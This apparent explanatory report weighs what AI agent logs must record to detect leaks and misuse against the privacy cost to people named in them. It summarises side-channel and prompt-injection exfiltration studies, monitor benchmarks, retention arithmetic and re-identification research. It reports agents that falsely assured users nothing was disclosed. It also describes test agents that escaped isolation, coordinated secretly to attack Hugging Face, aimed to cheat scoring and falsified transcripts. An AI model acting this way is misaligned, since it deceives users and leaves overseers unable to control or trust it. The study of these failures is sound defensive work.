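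Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, agents that had read a secret chose the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When they had read a different secret, they chose that option in 1.2% of sessions. At those rates, a website's operator who considered a patient equally likely to belong to any of eight departments could be about 88% sure of the patient's department after seeing the agent choose one.

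The size of the leak depended on the kind of secret:

| Kind of secret | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as an occupation or a confidential assignment | 72.8–95.6 |
| Sensitive affiliations, reading interests and sources of credit | 53.6–57.5 |
| Which services the user has accounts with, such as a bank or health provider | 2.6–13.9 |

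The wording of the tasks probably raised some of these scores. One task told the agent to register the user "by whichever route applies to them", and another asked for the most relevant resources. Such requests partly conflict with the privacy instruction, and an agent could reasonably think the general option would not satisfy them. However, agents also often leaked how a user's account was protected, although that task only asked them to get the user through a verification step. The websites were simple imitations, and real ones may produce different rates.

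Agents often leaked a fact after recognising that it was private. In 18.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote in its notes, before reaching the second website, that it would not share what it had learned. It still leaked the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of all leaking sessions, the agent assured the user in its final reply that it had disclosed nothing personal. An auditor who read only the replies would therefore see an incomplete record that also contained false assurances.

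Leaks were more common when the first task required the secret (average score 70.7) than when the secret merely appeared on the page (32.0). The agent wrote the secret into its notes much more often when the task required it. Shahriar and colleagues suggest three measures, which they did not test: carrying only necessary facts from one task to the next, preferring general options, and checking an agent's assurances against what it did.

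### Websites that use choices to ask questions

In AgentTell, the website observes an ordinary choice. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* examines choices that an attacker designs to extract information. On a page the agent visits, the attacker places a further-reading link to a website the attacker controls. That site offers pages on several topics, and each time the agent chooses a topic, the site offers narrower ones within it.

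An agent looking up precautions for Tom Hale might open the page on infection rather than the one on mobility, and then the page on chemotherapy rather than the one on organ transplants. Each request contains only a page address, but the agent's choice among the available pages can reveal private information about him.

The researchers compared six signals that such a website could use. There were four possible answers each time, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

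| What the website observes | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which of several pages the agent opens | 93.8% |
| Whether it opens a page at all, asked twice | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 73.5% |
| The order in which it opens pages | 67.9% |
| How much of a file it downloads | 62.4% |
| How long it waits | 58.6% |

These percentages leave out trials in which the agent gave no usable signal, including more than half of the file-size trials. Timing was the least reliable, so the outsider who encodes a department in the gaps between timetable requests would probably need to repeat the message.

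The full attack, SNOOP, uses the agent's choice of page. The researchers tested it on four agents with three models each, using 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation by 26 invented users. From the agents' choices, SNOOP reconstructed the concepts in the Stack Exchange questions with an average F1 score of 0.89 and the users' personal profiles with a score of 0.80. When the researchers replaced the choices with random ones in one configuration, the score for concepts fell to about 0.10, so the choices did supply the information.

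The headline scores are somewhat inflated. The score of 0.89 covers only the 94% of runs in which the agent produced a usable series of choices, and counting the others as zero would lower it to roughly 0.84. The scoring also gave half credit for closely related concepts. The setup helped the attacker considerably too, because the researchers ran everything on a saved copy of part of the web and put the link on 2,600 pages that they knew agents would visit early. A real attacker would have to publish or tamper with pages that the right agents happen to read.

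Four existing defences made almost no difference, and none reduced the reconstruction scores by more than 0.03. One marks web text as untrusted, one filters what goes into and out of tools, one checks that each action serves the user's task, and one tracks the flow of confidential data. These defences are designed to detect malicious instructions, irrelevant actions or confidential text in a request, and opening a relevant page involves none of these.

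The researchers then designed their own defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. It downloads every page linked from an outside page, regardless of which ones the agent needs, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs more, the system mixes its requests with random ones. This reduced the score for concepts from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker's reconstruction still contained nearly all the true concepts, but false ones now outnumbered them by more than two to one. The number of pages downloaded rose more than fourfold.

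For the clinic, downloading four articles and using one would hide what the agent reads about a patient's condition, but the agent can't hide which drop-off point it books by ordering extra taxis. The list of downloaded pages would also no longer show what the agent was looking for, so an investigator would need a record of which local copies it used, which is more sensitive.

### Why the monitor needs to know the secret

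Suppose an investigator finds this entry in the clinic's log: "09:15:40, taxi website, selected Oncology unit". The entry may record a leak, but the agent may also have chosen that unit at random or because it was the only drop-off point with wheelchair access. To tell which, the investigator needs to know which department is treating Tom Hale, whether the agent had read that before it chose, and what other options the page offered. Deleting the patient record from the trace removes the first two facts.

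The page addresses may not help either, because a site like SNOOP's can use addresses that only its operator can interpret and generate a new page for each visit. The investigator then needs a record of the page as the agent saw it. The log also rarely shows what the website's operator already knew, which is the V in AgentTell's condition. If the taxi company had driven Tom Hale to the oncology unit every week since March, it learned nothing new from the agent's choice.

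Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers plant the secret themselves. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) used one language model to coax private facts out of an agent over many turns of conversation and another as auditor. They distinguish explicit leakage, in which the agent states the fact, from implicit leakage, in which it gives enough clues to infer the fact. For instance, an agent that mentions sertraline and regular psychotherapy has implied a diagnosis of depression.

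To test for implicit leakage, the attacking model is made to guess the fact several times from slightly altered versions of the conversation. The auditor reports a leak if the same guess recurs often enough and is correct. It produced no false positives and missed almost no leaks, but Das and colleagues had given it the true answer. Without that answer, it could have measured how often the same guess recurred but not whether the guess was correct.

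A single session also can't establish that an agent's choices depend on secrets. A side channel is a pattern across many sessions, but AgentTell treats a leak as an event in one. The clinic would have to compare the agent's choices for patients from different departments, which means linking sessions and storing each patient's department with them. It could also test the agent with invented patients, as it could when testing network traffic. That would show whether the agent tends to leak, but not whether it leaked Tom Hale's diagnosis last Tuesday.

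The table below gives the least revealing kind of record that would expose each channel.

| Channel | Record that reveals it | What the investigator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing seen by a network observer | None | The trace is the same with or without an observer |
| Private fact in a tool argument | Content | The argument, compared with what the task needed |
| Needless detail in a message between agents | Content | The message, compared with what the second agent needed |
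| Needless detail in shared memory | Content, from linked sessions if the memory lasts | The session that wrote the fact and the one that read it |
| Injected web request to an unfamiliar site | Metadata for a first suspicion, content to confirm it | The destination, then the full address |
| Injected web request through a trusted service, as in EchoLeak | Content | The unedited answer and the email with the instructions |
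| Injected web request from the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak | None in the customer's browser or device records; content in the provider's log | The full address and the email with the instructions |
| Message encoded in the timing of requests | Metadata from linked sessions | The same unusual rhythm in several sessions |
| One choice that matches a secret | Content | The secret, the options and the agent's choice |
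| A tendency to choose according to secrets | Content from linked sessions | Different choices for people with different secrets |
| A website that narrows down a secret over several visits, as in SNOOP | Content from linked sessions | Pages with increasingly specific options, and the agent's choices |

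## Deciding which records detection needs

The records in the last table would reveal a leak to an investigator who already has the right session open, but a detector must first find that session among all the others. Because more detailed records compromise more people's privacy, a designer needs to know how much each added detail improves detection.

### Metadata alone

Metadata can reveal abuse that changes how much an agent does, when it acts or where it sends data. If the clinic's agent usually opens about 30 patient records a day for Dana Reyes but opens 900 one night, a count of its tool calls is enough to flag the change, and the clinic doesn't have to store any diagnoses.

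Metadata misses leaks that look like ordinary work, such as the taxi booking that mentioned Tom Hale's chemotherapy. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much agent misuse monitors would catch using metadata alone, so the case for relying on it depends on reasoning about particular channels.

Metadata also helps show which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists accounts, timing and routing among the useful but imperfect signals for this. A monitor that compares content across sessions usually needs those signals too.

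### The content of one session

Some abuse is hard to see in any single message. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets might ask about the security features of tickets, then about printing images at home, and later about resale websites.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much it helps to read the whole session. They built about 6,200 artificial sessions. In some, the user split a harmful task into three to 13 requests. In others, a tool result contained a prompt injection. A language model acted as the monitor and scored how suspicious each step was.

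The table gives each monitor's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random abusive session above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up requests | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole session so far | The agent's action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
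| The whole session so far | The combined intent of the requests | 0.960 | 0.521 |

Reading the whole session improved detection of both attacks when the monitor judged the agent's actions. The monitor that judged intent did no better than guessing on prompt injection, because the harmless sessions contained the same malicious text, which the agent had ignored. Even at its strictest useful setting, this monitor flagged 63% of the harmless sessions. In the clinic, it would flag every email from an outsider that contained hidden instructions, whether or not the agent obeyed them. Detection therefore requires a record of what the agent did next.

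These gains do not require a log, because the monitor can read each session while it is running.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag was timely, meaning that it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the attacker's goal. The monitor that read the whole session and judged actions gave a timely flag in 95% of prompt injections but only 43% of split-up tasks. No monitor exceeded 50% on split-up tasks, mostly because the flags came too early. A reviewer who opens a session at that point may find only preparations that many harmless users also make.

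Real sessions may be harder to judge than these simulated ones. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages, simulated the tools, and also served as the monitor for the figures above. The researchers repeated the main tests with other models as monitors, but not with sessions from real users.

### Sessions linked through an account

An attacker can also spread the requests over several sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that judge one prompt at a time with detectors that judge a user's history. The harmful prompts came from biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse to answer directly, and the harmless ones from questions on related subjects that those models answer.

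The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored an AUC of only 0.60 on the split-up prompts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts from the same attack raised this to 0.76, but a real defender might not have prompts from that attack to train on.

The researchers then gave the detectors a user's earlier prompts. The simplest version kept the most recent ones, up to about 100, but an attacker could defeat it by asking enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out. A better version scored every prompt on arrival and kept only the 30 most suspicious from each user, out of as many as 400. A language model then judged those 30 together.

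With this history, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while a larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The history therefore helped much more when the model was good at combining clues. Harmless filler caused many more false flags even with the better version.

This is the best evidence here for keeping some content after a session ends. It is also evidence against keeping everything, since the system can score the 400 prompts, keep 30 of them, or 7.5% of the history, and discard the rest. The 30 it keeps may be unusually sensitive, though. For a hospital pharmacist, they would probably include the questions about overdoses.

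### Sessions linked across accounts

If the attacker uses several accounts, the monitor must find related requests by their content. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search a bank of past queries for ones that serve the same hidden goal. A second model then judged the new query together with the search results.

Given one linked past query, the second model (here Qwen3-8B) recognised 52% of the harmful queries. Given five, it recognised 74%, and its precision stayed at about 91%. The comparison starts at one linked query, so it doesn't show how much the first one helps.

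The search became less reliable when the bank contained similar queries with other purposes. Among 50,000 real queries from public chatbot conversations, the top result had the right goal 96% of the time. This fell to 77% after the researchers added queries on similar subjects. For harmful queries alone, the five search models they tested scored only 51 to 62% under the hardest conditions.

Liao and colleagues warn that a detection system might combine unrelated queries into what looks like a harmful plan and block innocent users. They also say they don't know how common these attacks are, because they had no access to providers' private logs.

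Sun and colleagues identify a limit that better searching cannot remove. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker, who will combine the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers with innocent reasons. The service receives the same requests in both cases. Even if it kept every word for ten years, it could not distinguish the two cases using the requests alone.

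One study tested ten defences on 91 tasks, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of information. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

The result applies to defences where the operator must decide whether to release an answer without knowing who is behind each account. An investigator with evidence from elsewhere, such as the attacker's computer, could still connect the requests. The clinic can also connect requests more easily than the operator of a public chatbot, because staff log in under their own names and can't easily open new accounts.

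### Why most flags are false

All of these detectors face the same difficulty as someone watching the network for a rare topic.

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are abusive. That is a base rate of one in 100,000. A detector catches 90% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

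So fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, reading them all takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in about 111,000 harmless sessions.

The published tests fall far short of that standard. Pramod and colleagues set their monitors to allow false flags on up to 10% of harmless sessions. The best monitors caught over 90% of the attacks at those settings, but they could produce a million false flags on this service. AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare abuse is.

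### Keeping flags instead of content

A service can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated flags. For example, it might review an account only if the detector has flagged at least three of that account's last 20 sessions. This rule requires the service to store an account code, a date and the kind of flag, but not prompts or tool results.

Assume first that false flags are independent, so that a false flag on one session makes another no more likely. There are 1,140 ways to choose three sessions out of 20, which gives

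probability of at least three false flags ≈ 1,140 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011

A harmless account therefore meets the condition about once in 900,000 cases, while an abuser whose sessions the detector flags half the time meets it in 99.98% of cases.

If the 10 million sessions came from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, the service would on average wrongly review fewer than one account. If five accounts were responsible for all 100 abusive sessions, it would almost certainly find all five. But if 100 accounts had one abusive session each, it would find almost none of them. Because the rule relies on repetition, it cannot catch someone who steals a patient's record only once.

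False flags are also unlikely to be independent, because people tend to repeat the work that causes them. A security researcher who studies malicious software may trigger the detector every day and would then meet the condition by the third day. A pharmacist who checks dangerous doses might too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case in which the investigators were using an OpenAI model to study a hacking incident, and the model's cybersecurity classifiers interfered until OpenAI gave them access without those classifiers.

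The effect can be large even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose all 10,000 false flags fall on 1,000 of the 500,000 accounts, and the detector flags half of those accounts' sessions. Nearly all 1,000 accounts would then meet the condition, as would the five abusers. The service could exempt known researchers, but an attacker might pose as one or take over a researcher's account.

Refused requests can cause repeated flags too. Pramod and colleagues found in tests that, with most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of sessions in which the agent refused before doing anything harmful. Someone who repeatedly asks for something the agent won't do could soon be flagged three times. A service can decide as a matter of policy whether it wants to find that person, but a flag alone doesn't show that the agent caused any harm.

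Detection from stored flags also depends on individual sessions looking suspicious. If an attacker splits a task so well that each session looks ordinary, the detector flags those sessions no more often than anyone else's, and the attacker's account has a one in 900,000 chance of meeting the condition. Even if the detector flags them ten times as often, at 1%, the chance is only about one in 1,000.

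The service could also keep the detector's numerical scores, because several slightly raised scores can suggest abuse even if none is high enough to trigger a flag. If a detector had an AUC of 0.60, like the untrained Llama Guard, and its scores were normally distributed with independent errors, averaging 20 of them would raise the AUC to about 0.87. But at a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the average would still catch only about 7% of abusers, so scores this weak cannot replace the content when abuse is so rare.

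### The argument for keeping content for 30 days

Two large providers have argued for analysing content across requests, on the grounds that abuse split across requests is hard to spot. Under a rule that took effect in June, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). The rule covers business customers who otherwise have zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request.

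Anthropic gives examples of abuse that becomes visible only across multiple requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Other examples are state espionage and campaigns to steal data and demand money for it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explains that, for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, the company currently checks each interaction separately. It mentions attackers who repeatedly test safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop. OpenAI proposes to look for such patterns without letting its staff read the content.

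The examples support looking beyond a single request, but not all of them require keeping 30 days of text. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop does so within one task, so a monitor can catch it before the session ends. Hundreds of near-identical prompts are likely to arrive within hours or days. To find them, a provider could store a short fingerprint of each prompt, computed so that similar texts have similar fingerprints. Espionage is a stronger reason to keep the text, because the tasks involved may differ from each other and continue for weeks.

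Neither announcement gives the figures needed to judge the policy, such as how many cases cross-request checks have found that checks of single requests missed. Anthropic also does not explain in its announcement why it chose 30 days rather than seven. It refers to a separate technical paper for its threat model, and OpenAI promised its own paper for September.

The academic studies do not show how long to keep the records either. Brown and colleagues varied the number of prompts in a user's history but not the number of days it covered. Liao and colleagues used a bank of real queries that had no chronological order.

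The value of a longer period depends largely on how often abusers act. The three-flag rule can illustrate this if it counts flags within a set number of days instead of within 20 sessions. The table assumes that flags are independent and that the detector flags half of abusive sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Account | Chance of three flags within 7 days | Chance of three flags within 30 days |
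|---|---|---|
| Abuser with one session a day | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| Abuser with one session a week | 0% | 31–50% |
| Harmless user with one session a day | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 250,000 |

A 30-day period helps a great deal against a weekly abuser. It adds less against a daily abuser than the table suggests, because one who escapes notice one week may be caught the next. The longer period also makes a false alarm over a hundred times more likely. Because this rule uses only flags, the table supports keeping flags for 30 days but gives no reason to keep prompts that long.

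A provider could test its retention policy by replaying confirmed cases with different retention periods, such as one, seven, 14, 30 and 90 days. For each period, it would report how many cases the detector caught, whether it caught them before the harm occurred and how many harmless accounts it flagged. The provider should then repeat the test with flags, scores and a short list of suspicious prompts in place of the full content. If the detector caught serious cases with 30 days of full content that it missed with seven days or a smaller record, that would be good evidence for keeping full content for 30 days.

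The cases would need to include some discovered without the provider's 30-day system, such as through reports from victims. Testing only the cases that system had found would make 30 days look sufficient, because the sample would be missing any slower abuse.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

Investigators may also need records that the detector did not. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

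They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators linked messages to the agents that wrote and read them to find out how the agents had divided the work. They used the agents' reasoning to study motives, which a list of tool names and times could not have shown. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

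OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. A later search for any agent that had used the message board produced 1,196. To check this larger set, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An investigation limited to sessions with obvious signs of an attack would have included far fewer of the participants.

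File and folder names, like web addresses, can contain messages. The agents wrote to each other by creating folders in a shared software store with their messages as the folder names. Many logs would treat these names as metadata. A clinic that keeps them as metadata may therefore also be storing content, but it may lose the evidence if it removes them.

Even these detailed records had gaps. The transcripts included the agents' private reasoning, one of the most revealing kinds of record, but lacked some of the simplest metadata. They gave approximate start and end times for each session but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity.

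Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and METR found evidence of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it identified were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. In the clinic, investigators should be able to compare an agent's trace with records that the agent cannot change, such as the mail server's log.

The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

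Transcripts alone were not enough, and the investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and the data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended giving investigators access to system documentation and information about an agent's tools as well as activity logs.

The dates give some idea of how long to keep such records. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. With a seven-day retention period, only records from July 13 onwards would have remained, and most of the attack was over by then. A 30-day period would have kept records of the whole attack but not of the earliest signs, because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

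Even a 30-day retention period would have been too short without an order to stop deletion. The investigators received the larger set of transcripts during a visit that began on August 15. By then, a strict 30-day rule would have deleted everything from before July 16. A short retention period may work for investigations if the organisation notices an incident quickly and can preserve the relevant records at once.

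OpenAI did not notice the attack quickly enough to prevent it, though the records were very useful for explaining it afterwards. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that there were signs of trouble well before the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

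The incident is a strong argument for keeping detailed logs of test runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that it happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were working on test tasks, so recording everything they did exposed few users, although the logs could still contain data taken from the organisations they attacked. The hospital can also record everything in its own tests with invented patients. Logging sessions with real patients in the same detail would intrude much more on privacy, and the incident doesn't show how many attacks on the clinic those logs would help to find.

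## Working out what the log costs the people in it

Tom Hale's diagnosis is already in the hospital's record system, and his daughter's email is in the clinic's mailbox. To judge how much the log reduces their privacy, the hospital has to work out what a trace adds to those records, who might read it, and how many people a leak would expose.

### Why a trace reveals more than a chat or a server log

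A web server's log might show that Dana Reyes opened the oncology calendar at 09:14, and a chat log would show what she typed. The trace of session 8831 combines both with Ruth Hale's email, her father's diagnosis and the model's guess about his immunity, in the order the agent used them. Without the trace, a thief would have to break into several systems and work out which entries belong together.

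People also tend to reveal more in a conversation with an AI model than in a search box. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who searches for "knee pain", which reveals little. An assistant would ask how the injury happened, and the person might reply with the date, the place and the sport.

Much of an agent's trace concerns people who took no part in the conversation. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classifies privacy incidents involving language models by whose data leaks and who sees it. For leaks of stored chats, it lists only the user as the victim. If an agent's trace leaked, the victims would include non-users such as Joy Okafor.

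### Contextual integrity

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the log can compromise privacy even if the hospital already holds all this information lawfully. As Mireshghallah (2025) puts it in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, whether information is private depends on who will see it and for what purpose, even for medical records.

The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes on. Ruth Hale's email takes part in two flows:

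| Parameter | Email to the clinic | Copy in the monitoring log |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth Hale | The clinic's agent software |
| Subject | Tom and Ruth Hale | Tom and Ruth Hale |
| Recipient | Appointment staff | A security analyst, perhaps at another company |
| Type of information | Chemotherapy dates, her night shifts | The same |
| Transmission principle | Use it to rebook the appointment | Use it to look for abuse |

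Three of the five parameters differ, although the text is identical. A record that is appropriate for the task may therefore be inappropriate for a monitor. The theory allows some new flows, but the hospital would have to justify this one by what patients can reasonably expect of a clinic. Ruth Hale might accept a program checking her email for hidden instructions, but she would have more reason to object if an analyst read about her father's treatment while investigating a slow web request.

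### Breaches and suppliers

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open and control. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. According to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*, companies use this kind of database to store and analyse logs, and the researchers found this one within minutes. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the exposure.

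Larger cases followed. Mireshghallah and Li report that a breach at OmniGPT in February 2025 compromised more than 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts. A year later, an independent researcher found that a wrong setting had left the database of the app Chat & Ask AI open to outsiders. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) gives his estimate as 300 million messages from over 25 million users. According to Enterprise Security Tech, he checked a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users, so the totals are less certain than the leak itself. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and had it write suicide notes.

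Chat & Ask AI passes its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app kept its own copy of the messages, so the leak did not require a fault at any of those companies. A hospital that buys its agent from a small software firm is exposed in the same way, however carefully the model provider handles the data.

Using an outside monitoring or analytics supplier can create another copy of the log. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data about its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations but, according to OpenAI, no prompts or outputs. If a hospital sent complete traces to an outside monitoring service, a similar attack could expose the patient records in them.

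These cases show that stored conversations leak, sometimes through simple mistakes, but they don't show how likely a typical organisation is to have a leak in a given year. They also involve chats and customer data, whereas an agent's trace may contain passwords or keys for the tools it uses. Anyone who stole a key to the clinic's mailbox could keep reading email until the hospital cancelled the key.

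### Other readers and other uses

**Insiders.** Some staff read conversations as part of their job. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini assistant stated that human reviewers read and annotate some conversations, and Mireshghallah and Li note that Google kept those for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. The clearer cases of unauthorised reading involve other kinds of record. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, which sells home security cameras, had watched thousands of recordings of female customers over several months before a colleague noticed. An insider at a hospital may know the patients personally, and a clerk who is curious about a neighbour would need to read only one trace.

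**Police.** Mireshghallah and Li point out that people ask language models for medical and legal advice without the confidentiality that protects a talk with a doctor or lawyer. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on a US warrant for the details of a ChatGPT user. Investigators obtained it after a suspect described his prompts to an undercover agent, and they used those prompts to seek the identity of the person who had typed them. Police could use an AI agent's log in the same way to identify anyone whose email or record it contains. Courts can also order a company to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete.

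Once a log exists, an organisation may find new uses for it. In September 2025 Anthropic began training its models on consumers' chats unless they opted out, where previously they had to opt in. It also extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who did not opt out. Business customers were exempt. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic's consumer policy that year also let the company keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. When abuse is rare, most flags are false, so a rule like this would mostly keep harmless sessions for longer.

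**Surveillance of employees.** The trace shows that Dana Reyes's session took 21 seconds. The hospital collected the traces to find leaks, but a manager could use a month of them to rank the clerks by speed or see who took a long break. France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023 over similar monitoring. The scanners that workers used to track goods also recorded pauses of ten minutes or more and items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, and the company kept the data for 31 days. Amazon disputed the decision.

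People who expect someone to read their words may censor themselves. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about US surveillance in June 2013. That is indirect evidence about agents, and it is unknown how much a hospital's log would change what people write. Ruth Hale might leave out the chemotherapy next time, and the agent would lack a fact it needed. Mireshghallah and Li cite research which found that withholding information to protect oneself makes a chatbot much less useful, so most users share it anyway.

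### Re-identifying people from text without names

An organisation can try to reduce all these harms by removing names and other direct identifiers from the log. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models could still work out who the people were.

Four of the studies used the same 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six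 identifications.

Those rates are high because the researchers concentrated on scientists, whose work is public and often unique. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so even the verified matches rest on judgement, and the researchers could have missed others.

Lermen and colleagues therefore built tests with known answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles. An agent with web search then named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per user. These users had not tried to hide their identities, and Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

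People are much easier to identify from longer records. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and tried to match the users across them. When the method was tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This suggests that keeping a log longer makes each person in it easier to identify and exposes more people, provided that the records are linked.

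Wen and Li tested whether models could identify people from interviews with the names removed. They generated artificial interviews from public information about 822 real people and tried 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five combinations identified the person 47 to 48% of the time. Some models could identify 15 to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

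The researchers then took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person and ran a standard tool to mask names, places and similar items. The average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The tool had changed 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and the years it lasted. The people came from a forum where users introduce themselves publicly, so these figures don't estimate the risk for the general population.

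Evidence from real chat logs is much weaker. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions. After they masked names, email addresses and file paths, an agent identified one person. The logs came from at most 12 users, which let the researchers confirm the identification but makes the result a poor guide to how often this would work on a large service.

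Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes identify people without being asked. They gave Claude 4.5 two small tables, one with anonymous records, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. In 16 of 20 cases with one type of clue, the model linked the records of the one person who appeared in both tables. A language model that checks a log for abuse might do the same.

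### What a "de-identified" hospital log still reveals

*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the clinic's situation. It used real but de-identified emergency-department records to simulate a hospital agent that consults AI specialists outside the hospital. The agent had instructions to withhold registration details, give an age range instead of an exact age and describe vital signs in words. A separate model then extracted the clinical facts from the agent's messages and counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the register matched them.

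The researchers call this number k. If k is 1, the facts fit only one patient. For several visits, they counted the patients who matched every one:

k(linked) = number of patients who match visit 1 and visit 2 and … and visit T

Suppose the facts from Tom Hale's March visit fit him and 11 other patients, and those from his June visit fit him and 11 different ones. Only he fits both sets of facts, so the two visits together identify him.

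In the experiment, the messages from a single visit were enough to narrow the patient to ten or fewer people in 48% of cases with one local model and 74% with another. When each patient's visits were linked, the figures rose to 92% and 99%. The researchers chose patients with three to ten visits, and the test assumes an attacker who can search the hospital's register. But after Wang and colleagues trained the agent to limit what its messages revealed in combination, they could not narrow any of the patients to ten or fewer people, even with linked visits.

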